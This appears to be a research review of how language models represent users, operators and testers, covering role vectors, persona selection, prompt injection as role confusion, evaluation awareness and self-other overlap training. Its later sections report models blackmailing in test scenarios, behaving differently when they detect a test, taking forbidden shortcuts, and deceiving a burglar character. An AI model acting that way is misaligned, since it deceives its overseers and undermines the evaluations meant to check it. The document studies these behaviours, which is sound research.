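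None of these router experiments involved a user. The next step would be to put "I believe the cup is blue" in a user's message, state the real colour in the system prompt, and apply the router from Anna's story. If the router made the model report the user's belief, users and characters would share it. If it worked for Mary but not for the user, that would be better evidence than the KaBLE gap that models treat users separately. Comparing a chat model with its version before fine-tuning would show whether assistant training had created the difference.

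The human-simulator problem would remain even if a model cleanly separated its own knowledge from its representation of people's beliefs. A model that stores both a fact and a person's mistaken belief about it can report the fact. But if the people who supply its training answers share the mistake, training will reward it for reporting their belief instead.

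## Asking a model to play the user

When a language model plays the user in a conversation, it often behaves like an assistant. Developers increasingly use simulated users to test their systems cheaply. These simulated users tend to be polite, wordy and cooperative, while real users often get confused, lose trust and leave before the task is done. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, call this difference "assistant bias".

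This bias looks like evidence that a model uses shared machinery for itself and others. If the same machinery produces both sides of a conversation, and developers have tuned it to write good assistant replies, the assistant's habits should show up in the user's lines too. The strength of this evidence depends on what training does to each side.

### What training rewards

In pretraining, a network learns to predict everyone who speaks in a text. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, expresses this as a mixture over speakers. If *c* is the conversation so far and *u* is the next thing someone says, then

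p(*u* | *c*) = ∫ p(*u* | *c*, *z*) p(*z* | *c*) d*z*,

where *z* stands for everything about the speaker that affects their words, such as their beliefs and intentions. A network that predicts text well behaves as if it tracked *z*, though Kang doesn't claim that it literally carries out this calculation. A user and an assistant are just two possible speakers.

Training for chat treats them differently. For supervised training, the loss is

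*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log p(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *m*ₜ determines whether it counts. In pretraining, *m*ₜ is 1 everywhere. In chat training, developers usually set it to 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the user's. The reinforcement learning that follows also rewards only the assistant's replies.

Let *L*_A be the loss on the assistant's turns and *L*_U the loss on the user's. A small training step of size *η* on the assistant's turns changes the loss on the user's turns by about

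Δ*L*_U ≈ −*η* ∇*L*_U · ∇*L*_A,

where ∇*L* lists how the loss responds to each weight in the network. If the two sides depended on entirely separate weights, the product would be zero, and chat training would leave the model's imitation of users unchanged. With shared weights, the imitation can get better or worse.

Pretraining should lead the network to use the same machinery for all speakers, since there is no assistant yet to reserve any for. Chat training should then pull this shared machinery towards the assistant. Both steps are inferences from the training objective, not findings. A large network could also learn separate machinery for the assistant during chat training, because the turn markers show who is speaking.

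Given the training objective, a model's ability to read users could also differ from its ability to write them. When the user's tokens don't count towards the loss, chat training still changes how the network reads users, because the assistant's reply depends on the activations over the user's message. But it doesn't reward the network for writing a realistic user.

### A direction for the user's role

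To find the difference between the roles, Jeong and colleagues took 720 real chatbot conversations, 30 from each of 24 categories. They had Qwen 3.5 9B write reflections on each conversation from the user's perspective and from the assistant's, using three wordings of the instruction. They then used GPT 5 Mini to judge whether each reflection suited its role, and discarded those that didn't.

If *h*(*d*, user) is the activation at the first token of the user's reflection on conversation *d*, the user role vector is

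*v* = average over *d* of [ *h*(*d*, user) − *h*(*d*, assistant) ].

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the subtraction removes most of what is due to its topic. The researchers then steered the model at one layer by replacing each activation *h* with

*h* + *α* ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖.

At *α* = 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as the activation itself, which is a strong push.

Any two sets of activations with different averages will produce a vector like this, so its effects are more informative than its existence. In one test, the model received a goal, such as assembling flat-pack furniture, and wrote a request for help without being told to sound like a user. Without steering, it asked the assistant to review the manual, organise the parts and tools, and guide it through each step. It wrote two short sentences asking for help when steered towards the user, and a long paragraph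 of specifications when steered towards the assistant.

GPT 5 Mini rated these requests from 1 to 5 for how closely their style resembled a user's, based on whether they were short and informal and gave few details. Steering towards the user raised the average from 1.53 to 3.42, while steering equally far towards the assistant lowered it to 1.05. Scores from thirty human raters rose similarly, from 2.23 to 3.77. But steering also made the model copy more of the goal's wording, which made up about 30% of a request at *α* = 0.1 and 63% at *α* = 0.3. Copying a short goal makes a request brief without requiring any grasp of how users write.

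The table shows this test alongside two others, in which the model predicted when users would leave a conversation or played a maths student.

| Qwen 3.5 9B | No steering | *α* = 0.1 | *α* = 0.2 | *α* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-like style of requests (1–5) | 1.53 | 1.85 | 2.84 | 3.42 |
| Conversations in which it predicts that the user leaves | 48% | 52% | 56% | 67% |
| Predictions of the exact turn at which the user left | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
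| Similarity to real maths students, no profile (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 2.70 | 2.73 |
| The same, with a profile of the student's writing style | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.33 | 3.20 |
| The same, with a profile of how the student interacts | 3.19 | 3.24 | 3.22 | 2.97 |

The researchers tested predictions about leaving on 735 real conversations that had all ended after eight exchanges. Steering made the model predict more departures, but at *α* = 0.3 it predicted the right moment no more often than without steering, so the extra departures came too early. Predicted departures also rose more in conversations that ended with the user's goal met (from 27% to 56%) than in those where the assistant had failed in some way (from 52% to 69%). A better model of users should have shown the larger rise where the assistant failed. Steering seems to have made the model more likely to predict leaving in general.

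Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern when predicting departures, and steering also made its simulated maths students somewhat more realistic. Steering changed the style of requests in both Llama and Granite 3.3 8B, though both sometimes wrote meaningless text at *α* = 0.3.

### What stronger steering costs

The maths test is closer to how developers use simulated users. The model plays a confused student talking with a tutor, and a judge compares the result with what a real student did. Steering raised the similarity in writing style from 2.10 to 2.33 but left the similarity in how students interact at 3.13. Adding a profile of the particular student to the prompt helped far more, raising overall similarity from 2.57 to 3.43 when the model reasoned step by step.

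Strong steering also made the simulated students unrealistically error-prone and doubtful. Real students made a mistake in 10% of their messages, the unsteered model in 13% and the steered model in 25%. Steering raised expressions of doubt from 39% to 57%, compared with 34% for real students. It made the rate of misunderstandings more realistic, raising it from 4% to 19%, close to the real 22%. But the simulated students asked clarifying questions about twice as often as real ones with or without steering, so the vector doesn't control everything that separates simulated users from real ones.

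If the prompt already included a profile, strong steering made the student less like the person described. A judge also ranked four versions of each conversation, one for each steering strength, by how clearly they expressed a feature of the profile. The most strongly steered version came last in 38–39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if steering made no difference.

A likely reason is that the vector averages over hundreds of conversations with different users. It therefore captures what those users have in common, and steering towards it can make the model less like a particular user. A result without steering fits this explanation. The average activation along the vector was lower when the prompt gave detailed instructions about the user's writing style (−1.80) than when it gave only the user's goal (−1.69). But strong steering may also make it harder for a model to follow any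 detailed instruction. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the loss is specific to the user's role.

Activation along the vector also partly indicates how realistic an unsteered simulation is. Across 3,150 maths conversations, it correlated at 0.52 with similarity in writing style, but only at 0.20 with similarity in interaction. In another set of conversations, activation fell as the exchange went on, as if the model were returning to the assistant's role. The vector Jeong and colleagues found is closer to a setting for the user's role than to a model of any individual user.

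### Base models as users

If chat training causes assistant bias, a base model, which has had only pretraining, should play the user better than a chat-trained one. Kang compared seven open-weight base models with their chat-trained versions on five collections of conversations.

One measure was perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so a lower perplexity on human text means that the model predicts that text better. On replies from Reddit, Mistral-Small-24B had a perplexity of about 11 before chat training and 13 after (losses of 2.37 and 2.60). Qwen3-14B's perplexity rose from about 13 to 86 (losses of 2.59 and 4.45). The chat version of Qwen predicted its own simulated replies much better, with a perplexity of around 3.

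Another measure compares whole collections of messages, with a score of 1 meaning they are statistically indistinguishable. Base models scored 0.95–0.97 on Reddit and on two collections of chatbot conversations, and their chat versions scored substantially lower.

In one travel-planning example, the simulated user has a list of private preferences, including outdoor seating and precautions against COVID, and the assistant opens by asking how they are. The real person and the base model both reply that they are fine. The chat model says it is good, then immediately asks for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, chat models expressed 2.8–6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9–1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. Kang notes that part of this gap arises because chat models repeat the preferences almost word for word, which makes them easier to count.

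The comparison between base and chat models varies both the training and the instructions. Base models continued the conversation, while chat models were told to simulate a user. The chat models' replies may therefore show how an assistant does that task more than how the network models users. Kang similarly describes the result as the assistant's "interpretation" of how a user ought to behave. Having chat models continue the user's turn directly would separate the effect of training from that of the instruction.

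Kang also gave base models a consistent persona by first having base models write first-person life stories in response to prompts such as "Tell me about yourself". A base model then answered survey questions as a continuation of one of these stories. When the stories matched the demographics of the people surveyed, the models reproduced the distribution of answers in Pew Research Center surveys better than with earlier ways of specifying a persona. With longer, more consistent stories, the models also reproduced some of the mistakes that American partisans make about each other. These experiments mainly compare ways of setting up a persona, so they are weaker evidence about chat training than the comparisons between matched pairs of models.

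These results show that shared machinery doesn't produce assistant bias by itself. A base model writes every speaker with one set of weights, yet the users it writes don't sound like assistants. Shared machinery could still produce the bias after developers train the model on the assistant's side of the conversation.

### One character among many, or a privileged one

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that chat training leaves this basic arrangement in place. In their account, the network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The user would then be another character the same network can write.

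Several findings suggest that language models build the assistant from representations they also use for other characters, rather than learning it from scratch. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its chat version, so the concepts they pick out seem to survive chat training. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active when people in a text display those traits, and when researchers add these features to the model's activations, the assistant displays the traits too. Claude also writes of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar, as if the assistant were one of the humans in its training text.

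In an exchange quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that Claude "realizes" the assistant instead of playing it as just another role. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote Anthropic's account, asked what the model would then be doing when it writes the user's turn, or answers as John F. Kennedy in a transcript. He acknowledged that chat training might make the assistant special, but said this was an empirical question and much of the evidence was against it.

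*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* gives a different argument for the special status of the assistant. A model that took itself to be Kennedy would keep running into contradictions, because it can write in every common programming language but cannot phone Kennedy's wife. A model that takes itself to be an AI assistant encounters what it should expect, such as users and Python interpreters. Training in which the model acts and sees the results should therefore make it more likely to take itself to be the assistant. A model that took itself to be the user would also run into contradictions, because the user has a body.

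The essay also questions whether shared representations are evidence against the assistant having a privileged status. If a man came to believe that he was Jesus, his brain would presumably keep using the same representations of the world and change only what it treated as "self". Similarly, the assistant could have a special status in the network and still share its representations with users and characters, which is a good reason to treat these as separate questions. But the essay offers no measurements, and its main prediction, that it would be hard to train a model that programs well and believes it is Kennedy, is untested.

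Some measurements bear on the dispute. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a direction in the activations that corresponds to the default assistant and also encodes properties of the character types the assistant draws on. Deliberate prompts can move a model along this direction, away from the assistant, and some ordinary conversations do so gradually. That fits the view that the assistant is a character selected by training. But Kang cites the same work as evidence that the assistant's influence persists even when a prompt assigns another persona, as we would expect if the assistant were a privileged character.

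A coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues gives better evidence of privilege. A user says that the assistant will get a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads, and will have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's sentence reporting the result, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, although a user with a fair coin should report both about equally often. The assistant's preferences seem to have influenced the user's words. To attribute this to chat training, we would want to see that the base model lacks the preference, and that the chat model still favors the harmless task when the two sides of the coin are swapped.

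Chat training also appears to affect how a model reads users. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) translated a model's activations into words while it read a message from a user whose pain had gone after taking Tylenol. The chat model's words included "safe" after a normal dose and "dangerous" after an overdose, while the base model's were words like "pain" and "feels" at both doses. The chat model was already representing information the assistant would need while it read the user's message. This fits the idea that chat training shapes the reading of users for the assistant's purposes, but it doesn't require a separate store of knowledge about them.

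### Writing a user and reading one

The role vector fits the shared-mechanism account well. User and assistant differ along a direction that researchers can adjust, and intermediate settings give intermediate styles, as if one writer were changing voice. But two separate systems could behave in the same way. Let *U* be the output of machinery reserved for users and *A* the output of machinery reserved for the assistant, and suppose that a role setting *r* between 0 and 1 blends them:

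output = (1 − *r*) *A* + *r* *U*.

Raising *r* would make the text gradually more user-like even if *U* and *A* had nothing in common. The caricatured maths students are weak evidence against this arrangement. Turning up an accurate model of users should make the students realistic, but strong steering can distort any system.

The vector is limited in a more basic way as evidence about the user model, because Jeong and colleagues took it from text the model was about to write as a user, not from the activations over a real user's message. In the meeting example, reading the user means working out that they expect the meeting on Tuesday, while playing the user means writing what someone with that expectation would say next. A network could do both with one representation of the belief, but it could also write the user's lines from general habits of dialogue. Experiments on Claude make some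 overlap plausible, since Claude uses the same emotion vectors for whoever is speaking, but they didn't cover beliefs.

One of Kang's experiments suggests that chat models retain knowledge of users that they don't apply when writing user messages. A base model wrote several possible user messages, and a chat model chose one without changing it. Kang compared the mix of conversational moves in these messages, such as making a request or giving information, with that of real users, using a measure on which 0 means identical. The base models alone scored about 0.18 and the chat models between 0.12 and 0.20, while the combination scored 0.09. But the chat model may have chosen by judging which message suited the conversation, without representing the user in any detail.

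Researchers could test for a common representation by finding the direction for the user's belief about the meeting while the model reads the conversation. They would then steer that belief from Tuesday to Wednesday and have the model continue the conversation once as the user and once as the assistant. If the user started to plan for Wednesday and the assistant stopped correcting them, the same representation would be guiding both continuations. If only the assistant's continuation changed, the model would be writing the user's turn from something other than what it had inferred about this user. Running the test on a base model and its chat version would show whether chat training had separated the representations used for the two roles.

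## How models represent operators and testers

The user writes to the model during the conversation, but the operator usually writes the system prompt before it starts. The model receives only this prompt from the operator, and the prompt may not mention its author. The model could therefore represent a set of instructions, a person behind them, or both.

Suppose the operator of an office assistant writes "Remind everyone to bring their reports to Tuesday's meeting", but the calendar shows the meeting on Wednesday. One network might represent only the instruction, as a rule not attributed to anyone, while another might also represent the operator as someone who wants the reports at the meeting and has the wrong day. Both could tell the user to bring the report on Wednesday. The first might have learned from many examples to use the calendar's date when an instruction gives a different one,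 while the second would infer what the operator wanted.

As with reading probes, asking whether the person who wrote the instructions knows the right day could itself cause the network to compute an author. A better test would read the activations before anyone asks, and vary the author and the instructions separately. Researchers could attribute the same instructions to the head of the office or to a new intern, then have each of them give different instructions. If part of the activations tracked the author across different instructions, and also affected the reply, it would be hard to describe as a record of the instructions alone.

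So far, the evidence shows only that instructions persist in a model's activations. Pan and colleagues used a hidden prompt to tell Llama-3-8B-Instruct to pretend to be a famous person or fictional character. They then gave their decoder, which answers questions about activations, only the activations over the user's messages. Its accuracy in identifying the persona was 10.8 percentage points higher than GPT-4's, although GPT-4 could read both the messages and the replies. The activations over the user's messages therefore contained information about the hidden prompt. But that information concerned the role the assistant should play, and the task didn't require the network to represent whoever had assigned the role.

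A trace like this may also have little effect on the answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models labeled as true 41–89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500, compared with 3–6% without the persona, and probes for truth shifted in the same direction. Yet removing the directions the probes had found reduced the persona's effect on the answers by at most 13%. Ghosh is less sure what does produce the effect. If a probe found the operator's instructions in the activations, researchers would likewise need to test whether removing the directions it found changed the answers.

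### Markers, ranks and style

Markers separate the system prompt, the user's turns and the assistant's turns, and assign each stretch of text a role. Newer systems add roles for the model's reasoning and for the output of tools, such as a web page the assistant has opened. The role determines how much authority the text should have. The system prompt has more authority than the user's turns, and the model should use tool output to inform its reply but not follow instructions in it.

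Developers train models to put the operator's instructions above the user's, a ranking that Wallace and colleagues described in 2024 as an instruction hierarchy. If the operator limits an assistant to questions about office schedules and a user tells it to ignore that limit, the assistant should follow the operator.

Later research suggests that models often learn the ranking only superficially. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites studies from 2025 in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. Another study found that a model can learn a shortcut that ignores the role if the same task always appears in the same role during fine-tuning. In such cases, behaviour alone can't show whether the network misidentified the source of the text or identified it correctly without applying its rank.

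To distinguish these explanations, Ye and colleagues trained probes to read the perceived source of a passage. They put the same passages of ordinary web text inside the markers for each of five roles, so the probes could learn only how the markers changed the activations. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning received an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's.

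The style of a passage therefore outweighed its formal marker. Several other models showed the same pattern. When text marked as tool output sounded like a user's, the probes assigned a probability below 20% that it was tool output. Models that mistake the source of a text this way are also more likely to follow instructions they should ignore.

It may seem odd that a probe trained only on markers should respond to style. Suppose the log-odds that a passage comes from the user rather than a tool are

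*ℓ* = 3*m* + 4.5*s*,

where *m* is +1 for a user marker and −1 for a tool marker, and *s* is +1 for a user's style, −1 for a tool's style and 0 for neutral text. On neutral text, *ℓ* is 3 or −3, so the probe gives a probability of 95% or 5% and looks like an excellent reader of markers. If text in a user's style carries a tool marker, *ℓ* = −3 + 4.5 = 1.5, and the probe gives an 82% probability that the user wrote it.

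Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in the model's internal representations. That goes further than the evidence, because the model could still represent the marker along a direction these probes don't measure. A probe trained on passages whose style and marker conflict would show whether it does. If that probe could recover the marker, the network would contain the right information about the source but not use it where it's needed.

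The result suggests that the network represents users, tools and its own reasoning as alternative sources of a text. This is a form of shared machinery, but it is weak evidence about how the network represents people, since a text can also come from a web page, which has no beliefs. If style matters more than the marker, the network may partly represent an operator's chatty, first-person system prompt as a user's message.

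### When the model recognises the user

Sometimes the text around a conversation identifies the user by name. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the model the email address of the user's account. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether such information changes a model's behaviour on tasks where it should make no difference.

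One study used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public. For each identity, Claude received a name, an email address and a short professional background. Claude Sonnet 5 chose an action in ethical dilemmas and stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chances of solving hard exam questions and responded to borderline harmful requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded other replies. Every identity came with the same questions, so the questions can't explain differences between identities.

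The average effects were small. When the users were well-known AI figures rather than ordinary users, Claude's stated confidence in its choices was 1.4 percentage points lower, and its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 percentage points lower. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 percentage points on the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests.

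Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own choices fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. With 280 identities, chance alone would rarely produce a shift much larger than three standard deviations. Compared with borderline requests from ordinary users, Claude was suspicious of Askell's 7.3 points less often and of the linguist Emily Bender's 14 points more often. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results concern associations with a name, not the conduct of the people named.

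The team repeated the comparison for Askell on 24 models from six families. Stated confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was significant in 16. In a full run on GLM-5.2, the largest effects were again mostly for AI safety researchers, but Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first and Askell 45th. The effects therefore seem to depend on what each model has learned about particular people.

The two Claude models rarely mentioned the user's identity or a possible test in their reasoning. Another model checked that reasoning in 14,066 trials and flagged a mention of the user's identity in 0.84% and of a possible test in 1.5%. Only summaries of the reasoning were available, so the true rates could be higher. Across the 24 models, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 63%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Switching off Sonnet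 5's reasoning reduced the average drop in confidence for AI figures only from 1.34 to 1.07 points, so written reasoning can't be the main cause of the drop.

These results give some support to the idea that models use shared machinery to represent users and other people. A model has presumably learned about Askell mostly from text that discusses her as a third party. If that knowledge affects how the model treats her as a user, its representation of the user draws on the same knowledge as its answers about public figures. Her employer doesn't explain the whole effect, because invented people at the same organisations produced smaller shifts. But her name may simply make AI safety a topic of the conversation. Researchers could check by having an ordinary user ask for help with an article by Askell. If confidence fell just as much, the topic would be the more likely explanation. If it fell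 only when she was the user, the model would be applying what it has learned about her to the user's role.

A model can sometimes recognise people without being given a name. According to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus 4.7 Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude could name her from a short passage of an unpublished column. It also identified her from a film review, some fiction and a student's progress report. Given a friend's private message, it named two other people from the same circle. The tests were informal, and the model could make the same guess about the author of any text a user pasted in, so they don't show a representation specific to users. The explanations Piper received were often wrong, which is a reason to distrust models' own accounts of how they recognise people.

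### Recognising a test

A well-known safety researcher who asks a model about ethical dilemmas may well be testing it, which could explain part of what Zhong and colleagues found. Several studies have looked inside models for representations of being tested.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes features that Anthropic found active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features by steering, the model said much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Hua adds in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that features related to evaluations became more active during post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Anthropic also steered the model with directions derived from contrasting sentences that announced either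 a fictional or a real scenario.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported similar results with J-lens, a method for finding internal representations that can affect what a model says later. The Insider's Russian news report, *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, describes the test, which reused the email scenario where an early version of Sonnet 4.5 had resorted to blackmail. This time the model never blackmailed anyone, and the concepts "fake" and "invented" were active before it began to reply. After researchers suppressed these concepts, it sometimes threatened to reveal the executive's affair.

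These interventions changed the model's behaviour, but "fake", "invented" and "fictional" describe a situation, not a person. The network could apply the same concepts to a novel's plot without representing its author. Researchers could test this by checking whether the features are also active on short stories and fraudulent emails that aren't part of a test. If they were, and suppressing them also made the model treat the stories as real, then recognising a test would depend partly on a general ability to tell real events from invented ones.

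Another finding points towards general machinery. The Insider reports that the representations J-lens finds form what Anthropic calls J-space, and that without it a model still writes fluently and remembers facts but can no longer reason in several steps. A representation of being tested would then be in a space that also serves ordinary reasoning. A specialised component could still detect tests and pass on its result, because finding the information in J-space doesn't show what computed it.

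In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Part of that distinction may reflect surface features of the text, since test questions often don't look like ordinary requests. Researchers could estimate how much with a classifier that uses only word counts, like those Garg used for age and gender. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic warns in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

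### Behaviour fitted to a tester

Models can also behave differently when the text says openly that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two Claude models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. With an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

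Something in Fable 5.2 must register the added line and affect whether the model takes the shortcut. The model might represent a tester who is watching and would disapprove. It might instead have learned to associate words such as "benchmark" with careful work, without representing a tester. The line could also work as an instruction, by signalling that honest behaviour is the task. All three would reduce shortcuts, so the drop from 34% to 7% shows that the model has information about the test but not how it uses that information.

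OpenAI notes that a model engaged in what it calls metagaming may reason that it should follow instructions because a monitor might catch a violation, without ever deciding whether it is in a test. Some models use "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, or keep changing which one they say they are in. A model can therefore adapt its behaviour to a tester without a stable belief that there is one.

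A better behavioural test would vary what the tester knows. The prompt could state that the tester reads every step of the work or sees only the final answer. A fixed association with the word "benchmark" should produce the same behaviour in both cases. If the model took shortcuts only when the tester couldn't see them, it would have to be using both the tester's presence and what the tester knows. But it could work out what the tester knows with the same general procedure that tracks what Bob can see in a story, so researchers would still need to intervene on the activations to identify the mechanism.

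### A human or a machine on the other side

A more basic question is whether a model represents its conversation partner as a human or as another AI. Metzgar's *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI* describes unpublished experiments on LLaMa2Chat-13B, the model in which researchers first read users' age and gender. Two copies of the model talked to each other for five turns. One copy's system prompt identified its partner as a human, such as Gregory, or an AI, such as ChatGPT. In a control version, "a human" or "an AI" appeared only as a meaningless code word.

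The label affected 17 of 23 measures of how the model wrote. The model asked more questions, used more filler words and referred more often to mental states when its partner was labelled human, and it was more polite when its partner was labelled an AI. The code word affected none of the measures. Probes applied just before the model replied identified the partner's label with up to 79.5% accuracy. For the code word, they reached at most 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

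The control shows that the words "a human" alone weren't enough. It doesn't show that the probe detected a belief about the partner, because the label had already changed how the model wrote in earlier turns. The probe could have detected the filler words and questions in those turns, which the code word would not have produced. Researchers could rule this out by changing only the label in the system prompt and keeping the conversation identical.

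Metzgar then steered the model along the probes' directions while it answered 60 questions, which changed 13 of 21 measures. In one example, when a user asked how to get a noisy neighbour to be quieter, the model steered towards "human" filled its advice with stage directions such as "smiles" and "giggles". The direction might therefore represent either a chatty style or a human partner.

To examine what the direction means, Metzgar also had the model process matched sentences about humans and AI systems that concerned mental matters such as attention, emotions and intentions. The resulting differences aligned with the probes' directions more closely than those from control sentences about shapes or about biological processes and their machine equivalents. Differences in formality, expertise and helpfulness didn't reliably align more closely than both controls. This is some evidence that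 the direction carries information about minds. It doesn't favour a separate representation of users, because the sentences were about humans and AI systems in general, not the model's conversation partner.

### Applying user probes to operators

The evidence on operators is much thinner than on users. Experiments have shown that instructions persist and that networks represent the source of a text, but haven't tested whether a network represents what an operator believes, wants or doesn't know.

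Researchers have yet to apply probes and steering directions trained on users to facts about the operator. A simple experiment could adapt the proposed age test, in which people mention an event from the year they started school. The operator would mention one event in the system prompt and the user would mention another, with the two swapped in half of the conversations. Researchers would apply the probe for users' ages at the end of the system prompt, and again after a question that mentions the operator, since networks may retrieve such facts only when needed. If the probe gave the operator's age correctly, operators and users would share a representation. If it worked for a colleague whose email the user had pasted in but not for the operator, the user and the colleague would share a representation that excludes the operator.

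Researchers could also repeat the income test proposed for the compact user vector, replacing the colleague with an operator who states an income in the system prompt. If raising the user's income in the model's representation also changed the model's answer about the operator's income, the edit would not be specific to the user.

Testing for beliefs would be the most direct way to find out whether the model represents a person behind the instructions. In the office example, the operator thinks the meeting is on Tuesday, while the user thinks it is on Wednesday, the day the calendar lists. Researchers would find a direction for users' beliefs about the day in other conversations, apply it to the activations over the system prompt, and ask the model what the operator believes. If steering towards Wednesday changed that answer to Wednesday, but steering towards Tuesday didn't change the answer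 about the calendar, the model would be representing the operator as someone with beliefs of their own. Researchers should also try an impersonal system prompt, such as "Meetings are on Tuesday", because the model may represent an author only when the text mentions one.

The findings of Ye and colleagues make one more control necessary. A first-person system prompt reads like a user's text, so a user probe might work on it only because the network has misclassified the operator as a user. Researchers should therefore write each fact in both a user's style and an operator's style, and test each version under both the user and system markers. If the probe worked only on user-style text, that would point to misclassification of the speaker. If it also worked on operator-style text under the system marker, the network would be using the same representation for two people it distinguishes.

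## Two safety proposals that depend on the answer

Some proposals for making AI systems safer work only if networks model people in a particular way. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to process sentences about others more like sentences about the model itself, and found that the models deceived less. Their method requires a distinction between self and other that supports deception, and that training can weaken without ruining the model's understanding of other people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued that researchers should put more effort into building capable systems that contain no models of people. That would require models of people to be separable from the rest of what a system knows and does.

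### Making self and other overlap

Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio define self-other overlap (SOO) as how similar a model's internal representations are when it reasons about itself and about others in similar contexts. The idea comes from research on human empathy. In studies they cite, people who had performed extreme acts of altruism showed more neural overlap in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits showed less overlap in response to pain. These correlations in humans are a reason to try the method on a network, but not evidence that it will work there.

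To measure deception, the researchers gave the model a scenario in which it is in a house with a burglar called Bob. In one version, the bedroom holds a plastic fork and the dining room holds an expensive espresso machine, and only the model knows this. The model and Bob both want to steal the machine, and Bob asks where it is. If the model sends Bob to the bedroom, the answer counts as deceptive.

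The training data are pairs of unfinished sentences. One sentence gives the model the goal of stealing an item and ends "If you needed to suggest one room to yourself". The other gives Bob that goal and ends with "to Bob" instead of "to yourself". Neither sentence names a room, so the model never sees an honest answer during training.

Let *a* be the output of the attention step at one chosen layer for the sentence about the model, and *b* the output for the sentence about Bob. If each has *n* numbers, the loss is

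*L* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)².

Suppose *a* = (0.9, −0.4, 0.2, 0.5) and *b* = (0.1, −0.4, 0.6, 0.5). The squared differences are 0.64, 0, 0.16 and 0, so *L* = 0.80 / 4 = 0.20. Halving every difference would reduce the loss to 0.05. The formula is symmetric, so moving *a* towards *b* lowers the loss just as much as moving *b* towards *a*. It therefore does not favour a model that treats Bob as well as it treats itself over one that treats itself as badly as it treats Bob.

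The table gives each model's average over five training runs. MT-Bench tests general conversational ability and has a maximum score of 10.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | When asked to be honest | After SOO fine-tuning | MT-Bench before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26, 7.30 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81, 8.40 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96, 8.50 |

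Deception also fell in seven variations that changed Bob's name, the description of the goal or the wording of the question. The average dropped from 57% to 12% in Mistral, from 98% to 10% in Gemma and from 100% to below 1% in CalmeRys. In a treasure hunt with quite different wording, deception fell from about 100% to zero in Gemma and CalmeRys, the two larger models, but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. The drop suggests that the training changed more than the larger models' response to the training sentences.

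The baseline seems to depend on details of the setup. The abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS site gives a drop from 95.2% to 15.9% for Mistral. Both versions report a large effect, so the difference matters little for the main result.

### What the fall in deception shows

Even if bringing self and other closer together reduces deception, the distinction between them may not have helped cause it. The training may only have taught the models to treat two kinds of sentence alike. A model that recommends to Bob whatever it would recommend to itself will name the dining room, and so will a model that always names the room with the more valuable object. In both cases, the answer counts as honest only because Bob and the model have the same goal.

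Two small changes to the scenario would separate these explanations:

| Scenario | Honest model | Model that treats Bob as itself | Model that names the valuable object's room |
|---|---|---|---|
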